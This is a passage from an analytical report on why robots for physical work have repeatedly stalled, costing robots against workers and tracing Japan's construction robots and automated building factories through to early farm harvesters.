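# Why automation of physical work has repeatedly stalled, and what that implies for embodied AI

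## What stalling means and how to cost a robot against a worker

Automation of physical work means giving machines the jobs that people do with their hands and bodies, such as welding, digging, plastering and picking fruit. Factories have automated a great deal of this work, but progress elsewhere has been uneven. Since the late 1970s engineers have built robots for building sites, farms and other workplaces. Many worked in trials, but few lasted as products. Interest has returned because of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Its developers hope that one learned system will do many jobs, whereas most older robots did only one. How much the older robots' record counts against the new machines depends on what stopped them, and much of that was the cost of a robot compared with the cost of a worker.

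Most of the record is narrow automation. A narrow machine does one task under conditions its builders planned for, and engineers have to rework it before it can do another. A typical example is a robot that only sprays fireproofing or only lays bricks. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, sort robot control methods into five levels. The lowest three are narrow in this sense: robots that repeat a fixed path, robots that adjust the path a little using sensors, and "specialised" solutions, which handle one problem on one hardware setup. Some specialised robots learn, so learning alone does not make a robot general. The fourth level is broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt with little work, and the fifth is a generalist that takes on a new job from an instruction or a quick demonstration.

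### Four stages

A robot for a given job can get to any of four stages:

1. A demonstration. The robot does the job, in a laboratory or on a test site, with its developers standing by.
2. A paid pilot. A customer pays to use it on real work for a limited time, usually with the developers' engineers still looking after it.
3. Repeated sales. Customers with no special tie to the developer buy or hire the machine, and some order more.
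4. A large share of the hours worked in a trade.

"Stalled" here means that a robot got as far as a demonstration or a paid pilot and no further. This can happen even to a robot that works quite well. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), an essay from the end of the 1990s boom in mobile robots, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described factory robots that were "technically successful" but "fizzled commercially." Small companies had built them to navigate by walls, doorways and bar codes, and many industrial customers were eager to automate transport, floor cleaning and security patrols. Most of these customers lost interest once they saw that installing a robot, or changing its route, took slow and expensive work by specialist programmers who were hard to find.

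Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, draws similar lines in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He separates the years needed for a solid laboratory demonstration from the years needed to deploy at scale, and both from the decades needed to reshape an economy. He thinks that working at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich in 1987, and in 2026 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in a handful of American cities but were still a tiny fraction of the traffic. This is one experienced person's judgement with some well-chosen examples, and it doesn't provide a precise schedule, but the separation of stages is still valid without one.

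### Structured and unstructured environments

A structured environment is a workplace that people have arranged so that they can program the positions of objects and the order of events into the machine in advance. The standard example is a welding cell in a car factory. Clamps hold each panel in the same place, panels arrive in a fixed sequence, and a fence keeps people out, so the robot can repeat one path all day with hardly any sensing.

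A building site is unstructured. Rooms differ, floors are uneven, other trades leave materials in the way, and the robot has to travel to the work. In *Economic Evaluation of Robotized Interior Finishing Works Based on Full-Scale Experiments*, Rosenfeld, Warszawski and Zajicek (1992) listed the help that their painting robot, TAMIR, required. A welding robot needs most of this help only once, when it is installed. Workers taped over the edges of doors and windows, and a crane or lift carried TAMIR between floors. An operator led it to each workstation, then levelled and calibrated it, which took about a minute each time. From each workstation it could cover roughly nine square metres of wall and ceiling. A typical 18 square metres took 9.4 minutes, of which TAMIR spent six spraying.

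A firm can pay to structure a workplace so that robots can operate in it. Moravec put the cost of laying guide wires for vehicles under a concrete floor at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The wires fixed the routes, so the vehicles were economical only in large and exceptionally stable factories. This spending is part of the integration cost, which is everything a firm spends to make a robot it has bought do a particular job at a particular site, including tooling, programming, safety measures and changes to the surrounding work.

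People often explain the difficulty of unstructured places by Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was very hard or impossible. He argued that this was because evolution had worked on seeing and moving for vastly longer than on abstract thought. Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested the claim, and that it looks true because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was also considered hard for machines until deep learning changed that in about 2012. The paradox describes the machines of 1988 fairly well, but it is a weak guide to which physical skills will still be hard in ten years.

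### The cost formula

A buyer can compare a robot with a worker by the unit, whether the unit is a weld, a square metre of paint or a picked apple. The worker's cost per unit is the hourly cost of employing them divided by the units they do in an hour. For the robot:

cost per unit = (yearly share of price and integration + maintenance) ÷ (hours worked × units per hour) + attendant's pay per unit + failure rate × cost of a failure

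The attendant is whoever loads and watches the machine and steps in when it fails. The formula leaves out materials, on the assumption that both methods use the same amount. *Economic Analysis of Robots Employment in Building* (Warszawski and Rosenfeld, 1997) uses nearly the same formula, but adds interest on the capital and the cost of moving the robot between sites, and counts breakdowns under maintenance.

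A robot's break-even speed is the output per hour at which its cost per unit equals the worker's. In an invented example, a worker costs $40 an hour and does 60 units, so a unit costs about 67 cents. A robot costs $100,000, and the firm spends another $200,000 on integration. Spread over five years, that comes to $60,000 a year, and maintenance adds $15,000. The robot works 1,500 hours a year, so it costs $50 an hour. It also takes up a quarter of the time of an attendant who costs $40 an hour, which adds $10. At $60 an hour in total, the robot must do 90 units an hour to match the worker's cost per unit.

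The table varies one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which combines two.

| Invented case | Robot's cost per hour | Break-even speed (units per hour) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $60 | 90 |
| Half the hours (750 a year) | $110 | 165 |
| Integration costs $20,000 | $36 | 54 |
| The robot itself is free | about $47 | 70 |
| Full-time attendant | $90 | 135 |
| Worker and attendant cost $20 an hour | $55 | 165 |
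| 4% of units fail, at $2 each | $60 | about 102 |
| 4% fail, and integration costs $20,000 | $36 | about 61 |

(Interest would raise all of these. At the 7% that Warszawski and Rosenfeld charged, the 90 becomes about 103.)

The robot's price matters less here than one might expect, since even a free robot would have to work faster than the worker to pay off. If integration is cheap, a robot can be slower than the worker and still pay off, which is why hopes for general-purpose robots depend so heavily on making integration cheap. *Models Matter* (2026), on robot arms that learn tasks involving contact and force, budgets the same $20,000 for setup and personnel, plus about $40,000 for hardware. That budget covers a minimal deployment, and a full industrial installation typically also needs vision systems, custom tooling and work on the surrounding cell.

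Halving a robot's working hours nearly doubles the speed it needs to match a worker's cost, because most of its costs are fixed. In cost calculations, building robots suffered most from low utilisation, the share of available hours in which a machine does productive work. Warszawski and Rosenfeld calculated the most a contractor could sensibly invest in a wall-painting robot that replaced two workers at $25 an hour and moved between 20 sites a year. The limit was about $174,000 if the robot worked 1,500 hours a year, $106,000 at 1,000 hours and $39,000 at 500. Halving the wage at 1,500 hours cut the limit to about $68,000.

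Warszawski and Rosenfeld's floor-finishing robot covered about 500 square metres an hour and saved the labour of three workers, so an eight-storey building with 8,000 square metres of floor gave it only 16 hours of work. Filling 1,500 hours a year would have taken about 90 such buildings, with a separate delivery to the site for every floor. At a more plausible 500 hours a year, the robot was worth $10,000 to $30,000 to its owner, which they thought "certainly infeasible". The formula multiplies hours by speed as if a firm could choose each freely, but on a small site a faster machine runs out of work sooner. An interior robot that could paint, plaster, tile and build partitions would have had 1,600 to 4,000 hours of work in the same building, which was already an economic argument for generality in the 1990s.

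Long hours can also make up for low speed. *Models Matter* estimates that a single arm running for 24 hours makes about 75% of what a person makes in an eight-hour shift, which is about a quarter of the person's hourly output. Two arms running around the clock would make more than the person, if somebody kept them supplied and running all night. Longer running time also helped a soldering robot in a South Korean factory, though to a lesser extent. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the robot was slower per cycle than the human workers, but they took a legally required ten-minute break every hour, and the robot's projected output passed theirs after about an hour. That projection uses the robot's nominal cycle time, so it leaves out the pauses and slowdowns that occurred on the real line when people reached in to load or remove parts.

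The attendant's term for the same robot depends on what the operator does between loadings. The robot needed an operator every 12 to 15 minutes for loading and unloading, and in between the operator had time to test finished parts. If the operator had only waited, the firm would have paid a full wage for tending the machine. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed that TAMIR's operator waited in this way while it set tiles and built walls, staying with the robot through stretches of 24 to 35 minutes in which it worked alone. On that assumption, the robot had no significant advantage over hand work in either task. Savings were also limited because materials made up 65% of the cost of robotic tiling and 74% of the cost of wall-building, and a robot can save only on the rest.

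Painting came out much better, at 1.31 shekels a square metre by robot against 2.84 by hand (roughly 59 cents and $1.28). When Rosenfeld and colleagues varied their assumptions one by one, only utilisation and the number of coats the robot had to spray changed the result much. On these numbers a painting robot should have found buyers, yet in 1997 Warszawski and Rosenfeld were still writing about a full-size prototype and estimating what a commercial version might cost. For one thing, the experiments had taken place in fairly controlled laboratory conditions. Warszawski and Rosenfeld also wrote that using such a robot efficiently requires considerable changes to the building itself, with wider passages, a suitable order of construction and careful planning of supplies. The 1992 calculation did not include these integration costs.

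Unlike the other costs in the formula, the cost of failures per unit does not fall as the robot works faster. In the invented case, 4% of units failing at $2 each adds 8 cents to every unit. That leaves 59 cents of the worker's cost per unit to cover the robot's $60 an hour, so the break-even speed rises from 90 units an hour to about 102. If each failure cost $20, failures alone would add 80 cents a unit, more than the worker's whole cost per unit, and the robot could not break even at any speed.

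The key factor is the job's fault tolerance, meaning how many errors it can absorb before its result loses its value. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that prices the mistakes of delivery robots, uses revenue of $3.49 a run and calculates how often each kind of mistake can happen before it wipes out that revenue, assuming there are no other costs. Spoiled food would wipe it out if it happened on 9.8% of runs, collisions with property such as mailboxes and glass on 3.0%, and collisions that seriously injure a pedestrian on 0.12%. A robot that completes 99% of its runs could therefore make a comfortable profit or a heavy loss, depending on what happens in the other 1%.

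### Success rates and interventions

Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, any of which can fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step job finishes without a failure about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, for software agents, that the probability falls below 50% at 69 steps. Completing 100 steps without a failure 90% of the time requires a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

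This is only a baseline, because a robot that notices a failure can try again. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates how much retrying helps. Let p be the probability that an attempt works, and α the probability that an automatic check judges the attempt correctly. The robot tries again with probability r = (1 − p)α + p(1 − α), which covers the failures that the check catches and the successes that it wrongly rejects. With up to k attempts, the step ends in a true success with probability pα(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹).

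If each attempt at a step succeeds 85% of the time (p), the robot detects 90% of its failures (α), and it can make up to five attempts, the step's success rate rises to about 98%. The success rate of a 20-step job rises from about 4% to 67%. If the robot detected every failure, the job's success rate would be 99.8%, so much of the gain depends on how reliably the robot detects its failures.

The retry formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same conditions, which is often untrue of physical work. A dropped tile is broken, and a misplaced weld has to be removed before the next attempt. Retries also take time. *Physical AI* (2026), a general account of the field, warns that a system can eventually succeed and still produce little usable work per hour. In the cost formula, retries therefore lower both the failure rate and the units per hour.

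When retries run out, a person steps in. An intervention is any moment when a person must correct, restart or help a robot, and the average time between interventions follows directly from the success rate and the speed:

time between interventions = 1 ÷ (units attempted per hour × share of units that need help)

For the invented robot at 90 units an hour:

| Units done without help | Average time between interventions |
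| --- | --- |
| 96% | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 67 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11 hours |
| 99.99% | 111 hours |

If each unit took ten steps and each step succeeded 99% of the time, only about 90% of units would go through without help, and someone would have to come and help every seven minutes.

The first two rows are the difficult ones. At 99% the robot needs perhaps a few minutes of help in an hour, but nobody can predict which minutes, so a person has to stay within reach. Unattended operation, with nobody watching or standing by for that machine, starts to look reasonable around the third row. Before that point, one person can look after several robots if they are close together and a stopped robot does no harm while it waits. Factories often meet both conditions, but an excavator on a remote site may meet neither.

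Because the formula includes speed, a robot that works half as fast goes twice as long between interventions at the same success rate, so a figure in hours can make a slow robot look better than it is. A separate survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), recommends stating the denominator of any reported intervention rate and reporting resets and assisted successes separately. The figure also depends on what counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026) tests a robot model in continuous runs, typically an hour long, and counts an intervention when, among other things, the robot exceeds a time limit that differs by task. A longer limit would yield fewer interventions from the same robot.

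The attendant's term should include help that is easy to overlook. Brooks counts three groups of people behind Waymo's driverless taxis: agents whom passengers can call, staff who can send instructions remotely to a car that is having trouble, and gig workers who close doors left open.

Moravec reported that around 2000, buyers of mobile robots routinely rejected machines that ran without fault for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but forgave a misstep after six months. For the invented robot, six months is 750 working hours and 67,500 units, so one misstep in that time is a success rate of about 99.9985%. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, estimates that a technology needs ten years or more of steady improvement after its laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9%, and another ten for each additional nine. By that rule of thumb, reaching the six-month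 standard would take nearly thirty years from the demonstration. Brooks based the rule on almost five decades of work on robots, nearly all of it before learned general-purpose models existed. Test results from 2025 and 2026 give the first real chance to see whether those models improve faster.

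## Japan's construction robots, 1978 to 2005

The largest attempt to bring robots onto building sites took place in Japan. From the late 1970s the country's big contractors developed single-task robots, and in the 1990s they put up whole buildings inside automated factories that moved up as the building grew. Many of these machines worked fast and saved labour, and the contractors published their measurements. But few of the single-task robots found a market, and by the mid-2000s the factories were disappearing too.

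### Why the contractors started

Robots had spread quickly in Japanese manufacturing. Kawasaki began making industrial robots in 1969 and Toyota had some on its assembly lines by 1974, while productivity in construction stagnated (Potter, *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, 2021). Hasegawa's *One Decade of Robotics in Construction* adds other motives for automating construction: a high accident rate, dirty and heavy work, long hours, and difficulty attracting young workers.

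*Research & Development on Robotic Systems for Assembly and Finishing work* (Ueno, Kajioka and colleagues, 1988) traces the work to studies and designs that the Japan Industrial Robot Association funded from around 1978. Potter also credits the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), but its money seems to have gone mostly to other kinds of robot. In Hasegawa's list of Japanese projects, MITI's laboratories were working on wall-climbing machines, remote control and robots for extreme environments. Albus's *Trip Report*, an American account from 1986 of visits to six of the largest contractors, found no significant direct government funding of construction research. But government contracts for large projects seemed to encourage new techniques, and regulators readily changed building codes to accommodate them.

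The contractors therefore paid for most of the research themselves. Each one Albus visited had a laboratory with more than 200 staff and a budget above $10 million, at a time when American construction firms typically spent nothing on research. Yoshida, an engineer at Shimizu, one of these contractors, wrote in *Automation and Robotics in Construction*, a survey from about 1991, that the contractors also had to take the lead in building the robots because equipment manufacturers were reluctant.

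By then Japan was in a building boom. Yearly construction investment rose from under 50 trillion yen in 1983 to about 70 trillion in 1989. Skilled workers were scarce, especially formwork carpenters and reinforcing-steel workers, so wages rose sharply and projects often ran late. Yoshida conceded that the robots had not come in time to relieve the shortage and that they were "not practical enough".

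### SSR-1 and its successors

Steel loses strength in a fire, so workers coat beams and girders with rock wool and cement. They spray it on by hand from a rolling scaffold, in thick dust. In 1982 Shimizu set up a team to build a robot for this job. In 1983 the team produced SSR-1 (Shimizu Site Robot 1), which Potter calls the world's first construction robot.

*Development of Spray Robot for Fireproof Cover Work*, by Yoshida, Ueno and colleagues, describes a robot that sprayed fireproofing onto overhead beams. The team bought a spraying arm made for factories and mounted it on a wheeled base. An operator taught the arm the spraying motion for a stretch of beam, and the controller recorded it and played it back. Workers laid a wire on the floor along the robot's route and put an iron plate at each stopping point. A battery-powered tractor pulled the arm along the route by following the wire's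 magnetic field, and stopped when it detected a plate. The arm then sprayed the beam while a plant at the foot of the building blew rock wool and pumped cement up to it through hoses. After finishing a floor, workers took the robot partly apart to move it to the next floor.

Shimizu tried the SSR-1 spraying robot on an office building whose beams were all 3.1 metres apart, so the robot could repeat the same motions. It sprayed almost twice as fast as workers did. But preparing it took 11.5 person-days, partly because it needed wire and plates and had to be lifted from floor to floor, none of which hand spraying requires. Its coat also varied more in thickness than a skilled worker's.

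SSR-2 needed no wire. It drove itself along a programmed route, then pushed a rod against the side of the beam at two points two metres apart. The difference between the two readings told the computer how far the robot had turned out of line, and it corrected its position. Preparation fell to about two person-days, and the coat became as even as a worker's. On two floors of a 40-storey building, SSR-2 needed 22 minutes for a unit of spraying that took a worker 51. The team's chart for 100 units also gives the hours that the robot added:

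| Hours for 100 units | Worker | SSR-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spraying | 86 | 36 |
| Finishing by hand | 26 | 26 |
| Teaching the robot | 0 | 36 |
| Transporting the robot | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 112 | 113 |

The robot saved half an hour per unit, so it had to spray about 100 units to make up for the 51 hours of teaching and transport. If teaching and transport still took 51 hours, spraying 500 units would have taken 361 hours by robot and 560 by hand, a saving of about a third. A tall building with identical floors could offer that much repetition, but most buildings could not.

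Shimizu next tried to shorten the time needed to teach the robot its motions. For SSR-3, a prototype from 1986, an operator typed in a beam's dimensions and a computer produced the motions. On the first two sites the coat came out uneven, because the distance sensor sat beside the nozzle and could not work during spraying. After the engineers redesigned the sensor, the robot's finish on two more sites was almost as good as a skilled worker's, and Ueno and colleagues declared the series complete. The robots did not replace workers across the trade, however. *Development and Application of a Fire Resistive Covering Spraying Robot* (Ikeda, Segawa and Yabuki, 2020) describes a new robot for the same job, developed because fewer people were doing it.

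### Floors, ceilings and simpler machines

Shimizu's FLATKN robot, which started work in 1987, smoothed concrete floors, a job that workers do bent over a trowel for hours. It had three arms with rotating trowels and ran on rollers. Shimizu had a person steer it by radio because the trowels had to suit the hardness of the concrete, which varied across the floor and was difficult to measure. At its first site the robot and two operators finished 600 to 700 square metres a day, and Ueno and colleagues put its efficiency at four to five times that of hand work. Its rated capacity was 400 to 800 square metres an hour, so a day's floor was an hour or two of work at full speed. Repeated passes over the same concrete may explain some of the gap, but the gap still resembles the shortage of work that Warszawski and Rosenfeld calculated for their own floor-finishing robot.

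The ceiling robot CFR-1 lifted plasterboard panels of 13.5 kilograms, which workers otherwise hold over their heads on scaffolding. It took a panel from a carrier, raised it and moved it into position, and a worker screwed it on. Ceiling work became 50% more efficient. By Ueno and colleagues' figures, a typical mid-sized office building has eight floors and 3,200 panels, and the robot could handle 25 an hour, so it would have had 128 hours of work in the whole building, or about three weeks.

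Simpler devices spread further. One was a radio-controlled clamp that let go of a steel column or beam once the crane had set it in place, so nobody had to climb up to unhook it. Unhooking took about 16 seconds instead of several minutes, and by 1988 Shimizu had used the clamp on more than 40 sites. *Development of the horizontal distributor for concrete placing* describes a concrete-spreading machine that went into use in 1983 and worked at more than 20 sites. Ueno and colleagues thought simple machines were practical for the time being because they were cheap and easy to run and maintain. They also admitted that many "construction robots" were not really robots.

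### Why faster robots saved little time

Potter gives several reasons why the single-task robots disappointed. They took a long time to set up and take down. They could not reach narrow spaces in buildings not designed for them. They had to work without interruption while safety rules kept people at a distance, which constrained everyone else on the site. When a robot did speed up its task, the bottleneck often moved to another part of the job.

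If a task takes a share *f* of the time needed to build a floor, and a robot does it *s* times as fast, the robot saves at most *f* × (1 − 1/*s*) of that time. For a task that takes 10% of the time, doubling the speed saves at most 5%, and even doing the task instantly saves at most 10%. The real saving is often lower. If another trade works on the floor at the same time and takes longer, the robot saves nothing. Setup also reduces the gain. Doubling the speed of a one-day task saves half a day, and half a day of setup cancels that.

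Manual work also limited the gains within single tasks. SSR-2 sprayed more than twice as fast as a worker, but people still finished the surface at the old pace, so spraying and finishing together went only 1.8 times as fast, even before counting time for teaching and transport. CFR-1 could not hang a ceiling faster than a worker could drive the screws.

The contractors' own engineers came to much the same view. Sakamoto and Kumano of Taisei, another large contractor, wrote in *Research & Development of Totally Mechanized Construction System for High-Rise Buildings* that single-function robots did not necessarily add value to the project as a whole. Hasegawa contrasted factories, which have many places where one robot can pay for itself, with building sites, where groups of people do many of the jobs together and there is little repetition. Ueno (1994), in *A Japanese view on the role of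 automation and robotics*, added that most of Japan's single-task robots were remote-controlled and could not save much labour, because each needed an operator. No one had settled who should own and maintain them, either.

### How many reached the market

The best-known count comes from Thomas Bock of the Technical University of Munich. In a short editorial, *Special Issue on Construction and Built Environment*, Bock and Yoshida (2016) wrote that engineers had developed more than 200 robots since the late 1970s, and that only about 10% had successfully entered the construction market. The 200 include service robots for buildings as well as construction robots. Bock and Yoshida did not list the robots, define success or explain how they counted.

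Other totals differ a good deal. In *일본 건설업의 생산성 향상을 위한 노력*, a Korean report on productivity in Japanese construction, 조, Tamura and Deng (2019) give a figure of more than 400 types in Japan, citing an earlier work by Bock. Ueno counted just over 90 in 1994, with only a few in use. Near-duplicates may explain part of the difference. Yoshida's table of machines from 1982 to 1991 lists a concrete surface finisher from each of Shimizu, Kajima and Takenaka, which could be counted as one type or as three robots. The table also includes tunnelling machines, pipe inspectors and window cleaners.

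So the 10% is an expert's rough estimate and needs a wide margin if used as a base rate for new robots. The low uptake is not in doubt, though. In 1991 Hasegawa put the worldwide total at more than 100 types, nearly all of them still prototypes or on trial, and few with any commercial acceptance. The duplicates also point to a weakness in the market, because each contractor developed machines mainly for its own sites. Three firms paid to develop a floor finisher, and each could use it on only part of the industry's floors.

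### Turning the site into a factory

Robots were poorly suited to ordinary building sites, so the contractors decided to change the sites. *Prototype Robotics in Construction Industry* (1989), a paper on one contractor's machines, argued that to get the full benefit of robots, builders had to change the whole construction system, as manufacturers had done with factory automation. In effect, this meant turning the building site into a structured environment.

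Shimizu called its version SMART (Shimizu Manufacturing system by Advanced Robotics Technology). Its first full use was on the Juroku Bank building in Nagoya, a 20-storey office block that Shimizu started in October 1991. Maeda (1994), in *Development and Application of the SMART System*, sets out the procedure:

1. Crews build the basement in the usual way. On the first-floor slab they then assemble the steel frame of the building's top storey, the "hat truss".
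2. They hang cranes and hoists under the truss, cover it with sheeting and raise it onto four jacking towers. The whole platform weighs about 1,200 tons.
3. A hoist picks up a column, beam, floor plank or wall panel at ground level. A vertical crane lifts the hoist and its load together. The hoist then rolls onto rails under the truss and carries the part to its place. A computer controls the route, and one operator runs the system from a control room in the truss.
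4. The columns and beams slot into each other and stand up by themselves, and the hoist lets go automatically. A laser shows whether a column is leaning, and the operator corrects it.
5. Robots weld the joints. One worker can look after two or three of the robots that weld columns.
6. The cranes bring in wall panels with the windows already fitted, and prefabricated units of piping and equipment.
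7. Hydraulic jacks raise the platform by one storey, about four metres, in an hour and a half. The crew then starts on the next floor.
8. After the last floor, the crew removes the sheeting, lowers the hat truss onto the building as its top storey, and takes down the machinery.

A floor took nine days at first and five by the end. It was rainy or windy about 20% of the time, but the weather never interrupted the work.

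Other contractors built variations on this. Obayashi's ABCS (Automated Building Construction System) was very similar, with automated conveyors and a covered factory on top of a steel frame. Taisei's T-Up started with the building's central core, which then supported a top floor of about 2,000 tons with cranes above and below it. *Totally Mechanized Construction System for High-Rise Buildings (T-UP System)* (Sakamoto and Mitsuoka, 1994) describes its use on a 33-storey office building in Yokohama, where the top floor climbed one storey every three days.

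Obayashi also had Big Canopy, a less automated system for concrete buildings. A temporary roof stood on posts outside the building and rose as the building grew, while a lift and overhead cranes delivered precast concrete parts. *Present Circumstances of an Automated Construction System for High-Rise Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (Furuya, Shiokawa and colleagues, 2000) covers the use of Big Canopy on four projects.

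Kajima's AMURAD system kept the factory on the ground. Crews built the roof and top floor first, jacks pushed them up by one storey, and the crews built the next floor underneath. *The Development and Application of an Automatic Building Construction System* (Sekiguchi, Honma and colleagues) describes the first building, a nine-storey block of company housing in Nagoya. Ten jacks raised it at 15 millimetres a minute, and by the end they were lifting about 3,000 tons. Hardly anyone had to work above the fifth floor.

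### What the factories saved

| System | Labour compared with conventional building | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMART (Shimizu) | About 30% less overall (estimate), about 50% less in the work SMART did | 9 days a floor, falling to 5 |
| T-Up (Taisei) | 30% less (forecast before first use) | 24 months scheduled, against 30 |
| ABCS (Obayashi) | Some improvement, no figure | 2–3 months saved at 20 storeys, 6 months at 40 (company's claim) |
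| Big Canopy (Obayashi) | 74–80% less for the building's frame | 6 days a floor, later 4 or 5 at best |
| AMURAD (Kajima) | 22% less overall, about 40% less for the structure | About 2 months saved on a job that took 10 |

The overall savings are much smaller than the savings in the tasks the factories took on. If all other labour stayed the same, the figures for SMART and AMURAD mean that each system covered only 55–60% of the labour on its building. The single-task robots were limited in the same way, but covered a smaller share of the work. The savings also exclude the hours people spent making the wall panels and floor slabs in other plants.

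Most of Big Canopy's labour saving came from prefabrication. Furuya and colleagues set the labour for a conventional concrete frame at 100. Precast parts with two ordinary tower cranes needed 38.6, and Big Canopy needed 20 to 26. The system itself therefore saved a third to a half of the labour that remained after the switch to precast parts. Potter writes that Big Canopy needed 25% of the labour of a more traditional precast system, but Obayashi's 25% is relative to conventional building. Potter also credits T-Up with a 70% cut in working hours. Before construction, Sakamoto and Kumano forecast 30% fewer labour hours and a construction period 70% as long as usual, so someone may have mixed up the two numbers.

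A climbing factory also saves time only if the building is tall enough to make up for the time spent assembling the factory, which was typically a month and sometimes two or three. Potter reports that a similar system, MCCS, saved no time on an eight-storey building. Obayashi's claims for ABCS suggest a limit of about that height. The claimed saving grows by three or four months between 20 and 40 storeys, or about five days a storey. At that rate, it would fall to zero at ten storeys or fewer. AMURAD saved two months at nine storeys, however, so eight or ten is not a firm limit for every design. Saving money as well as time would have required a taller building or more buildings.

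### Why the factories disappeared

Potter, citing Bock, reports that the factories were used in some form at least 60 times, while 조 and colleagues, also citing Bock, report more than 30 sites. By 2021 Potter could find no system still in use. Papers about the factories appeared steadily through the 1990s and then largely stopped. One of the last, Ikeda and Harada's *Application of the Automated Building Construction System* (2006), was about combining ABCS with conventional methods.

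Potter attributes the slow progress to a vicious circle. The equipment was expensive and sped up construction only modestly. Each factory could make only one building at a time, and a building still took months or years, so the engineers had to wait that long to learn how well a design worked. Improvement was therefore slow, which made the payback period long and further development hard to justify.

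The contractors' own accounts support the claim about cost. During the boom, when labour was scarcest, Sakamoto and Kumano estimated that T-Up's new machinery would cost about as much as the shorter schedule and reduced labour would save, so the building would be no cheaper. Costs could fall only if Taisei spread the machinery over more projects. None of the contractors' papers on SMART, T-Up, Big Canopy or AMURAD reports a finished building that cost less than a conventional one.

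Kajima calculated that AMURAD would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which Potter takes to mean 20 years at best. The payback figure comes from Potter's account, as Sekiguchi and colleagues don't give one. Potter's estimate works out to two and a half years per building, whereas the Nagoya block took ten months. At that pace, Kajima could have finished eight blocks in under seven years, but only if it always had another suitable building ready to start. This is the utilisation problem again, and a factory that takes up a whole site is harder to keep busy than a painting robot.

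Suitable buildings were also scarce. Shimizu used SMART again from 1994 on a 30-storey building in Yokohama, but Maeda and Miyatake write in *Improvement of a Computer Integrated and Automated Construction System* that projects of this size were not very common. They also say that the time and labour needed to assemble and dismantle the equipment was a major problem on the Nagoya job. The redesign for Yokohama roughly halved the specialist hours needed to assemble, adjust and maintain it. Shimizu reused almost all of the Nagoya equipment, but the larger floors needed 24 overhead cranes instead of ten.

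Potter is only partly right about feedback. Crews learned quickly because every floor repeated the last one. In addition to the improvement at Nagoya, the Yokohama crew cut its time per floor from seven days to five and a half. In AMURAD, the time to install each part had stabilized by the third floor. On Big Canopy's first building, average labour per floor fell by about 13% each time the number of floors built doubled. The equipment improved more slowly. Shimizu could test its redesign only on the next building, which took about three years to build.

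Big Canopy doesn't fit Potter's argument about slow iteration well. Obayashi ran four overlapping projects between 1995 and 1999, cut down and extended the same roof to fit different buildings, and designed new cranes and a new lift for one of them. The labour index was 25.6 on the first Japanese building, 26.0 on the second and 20.0 on the third. That is fairly fast iteration for construction, yet Big Canopy fell out of use like the other systems. After four buildings, Furuya and colleagues still listed making the roof simpler to assemble and dismantle as future work. High fixed cost and a shortage of suitable work seem to me the stronger parts of Potter's case.

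The economy also weakened. Shimizu began developing SMART in autumn 1990, near the end of the boom that had made labour scarce, and finished the first building after the boom was over. In 1994 Ueno was still forecasting rising investment and a shortage of more than two million construction workers by 2010. In 1997 Maeda and Miyatake wrote of a long depression and pressure to cut construction costs, although they still considered skilled workers scarce. In *Rapid Return on Investment by Innovative Methods in Construction*, Endo, Bock and Linner blame the downturn and a lack of economic feasibility for the end of development, which they say came before the contractors had earned back their investment.

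The slump probably determined when the contractors gave up, but it can't fully explain why they did. Taisei had expected no cost saving even in the boom. Contractors built many high-rise condominiums in Tokyo in the 2000s but did not bring back the factories. Lee (2015), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of Robot-based Automated Construction System*, reports a full-scale test of a similar system for steel buildings in Korea, outside Japan's slump. Productivity rose by about 9.5%, but the cost was about six times that of conventional construction. Repeated use would have narrowed the cost gap, since testing such a system on a single building is expensive, but a 9.5% productivity gain leaves little to pay for the machinery.

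Endo and colleagues think the contractors also sold the systems badly. The contractors used the savings to cut their own costs and paid little attention to the building's owner, who can collect rent sooner if the job is faster. In a simulation of a rental block in Tokyo, with future income discounted at 8% a year, an owner had a nearly 50% chance of losing money if construction took 20 months and almost none if it took five. But the simulation assumed that both methods cost the same, and none of the Japanese factories came close to cutting construction time by three quarters. T-Up's schedule was a fifth shorter than usual, and Shimizu found that SMART shortened construction by about 15%.

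## Farm and mine machines that lasted, and one that did not, 1960 to 2015

Japan's contractors had to reassemble their covered factories for every building. Some farm and mine machines did better, usually because people adapted the surroundings more cheaply, or only once. The tomato harvester, the milking robot, satellite steering for tractors and the driverless mining truck all found regular buyers and are still in use. Australia's sheep-shearing robots could shear a live sheep by the late 1980s but never reached the market.

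### A tomato bred for the machine

In 1942 Jack Hanna, a vegetable researcher at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis), began breeding tomatoes that would ripen evenly and survive mechanical picking. The engineer Coby Lorenzen began working with Hanna on a harvester in 1949, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*. Calisphere, an online archive of Californian collections, dates the commercial version to 1959, when Blackwelder Manufacturing took up the design.

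The harvester pulls whole plants out of the ground, runs them through blades and shakers, and carries the tomatoes along conveyor belts to a bin (de la Peña, 2013). This kills the plant, so the machine can harvest it only once, and nearly all the fruit has to be ripe on the same day. The fruit also has to come off the stem easily without splitting. Hanna's new variety, VF-145, met these requirements. The early machines could not separate good fruit from bad, so workers rode on both sides of the belt and picked out green tomatoes, mouldy ones and lumps of soil (Soundings, *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*). A hand crew of about 30 could pick 75 tons a day. An early harvester did the same in ten hours with a little over a dozen sorters.

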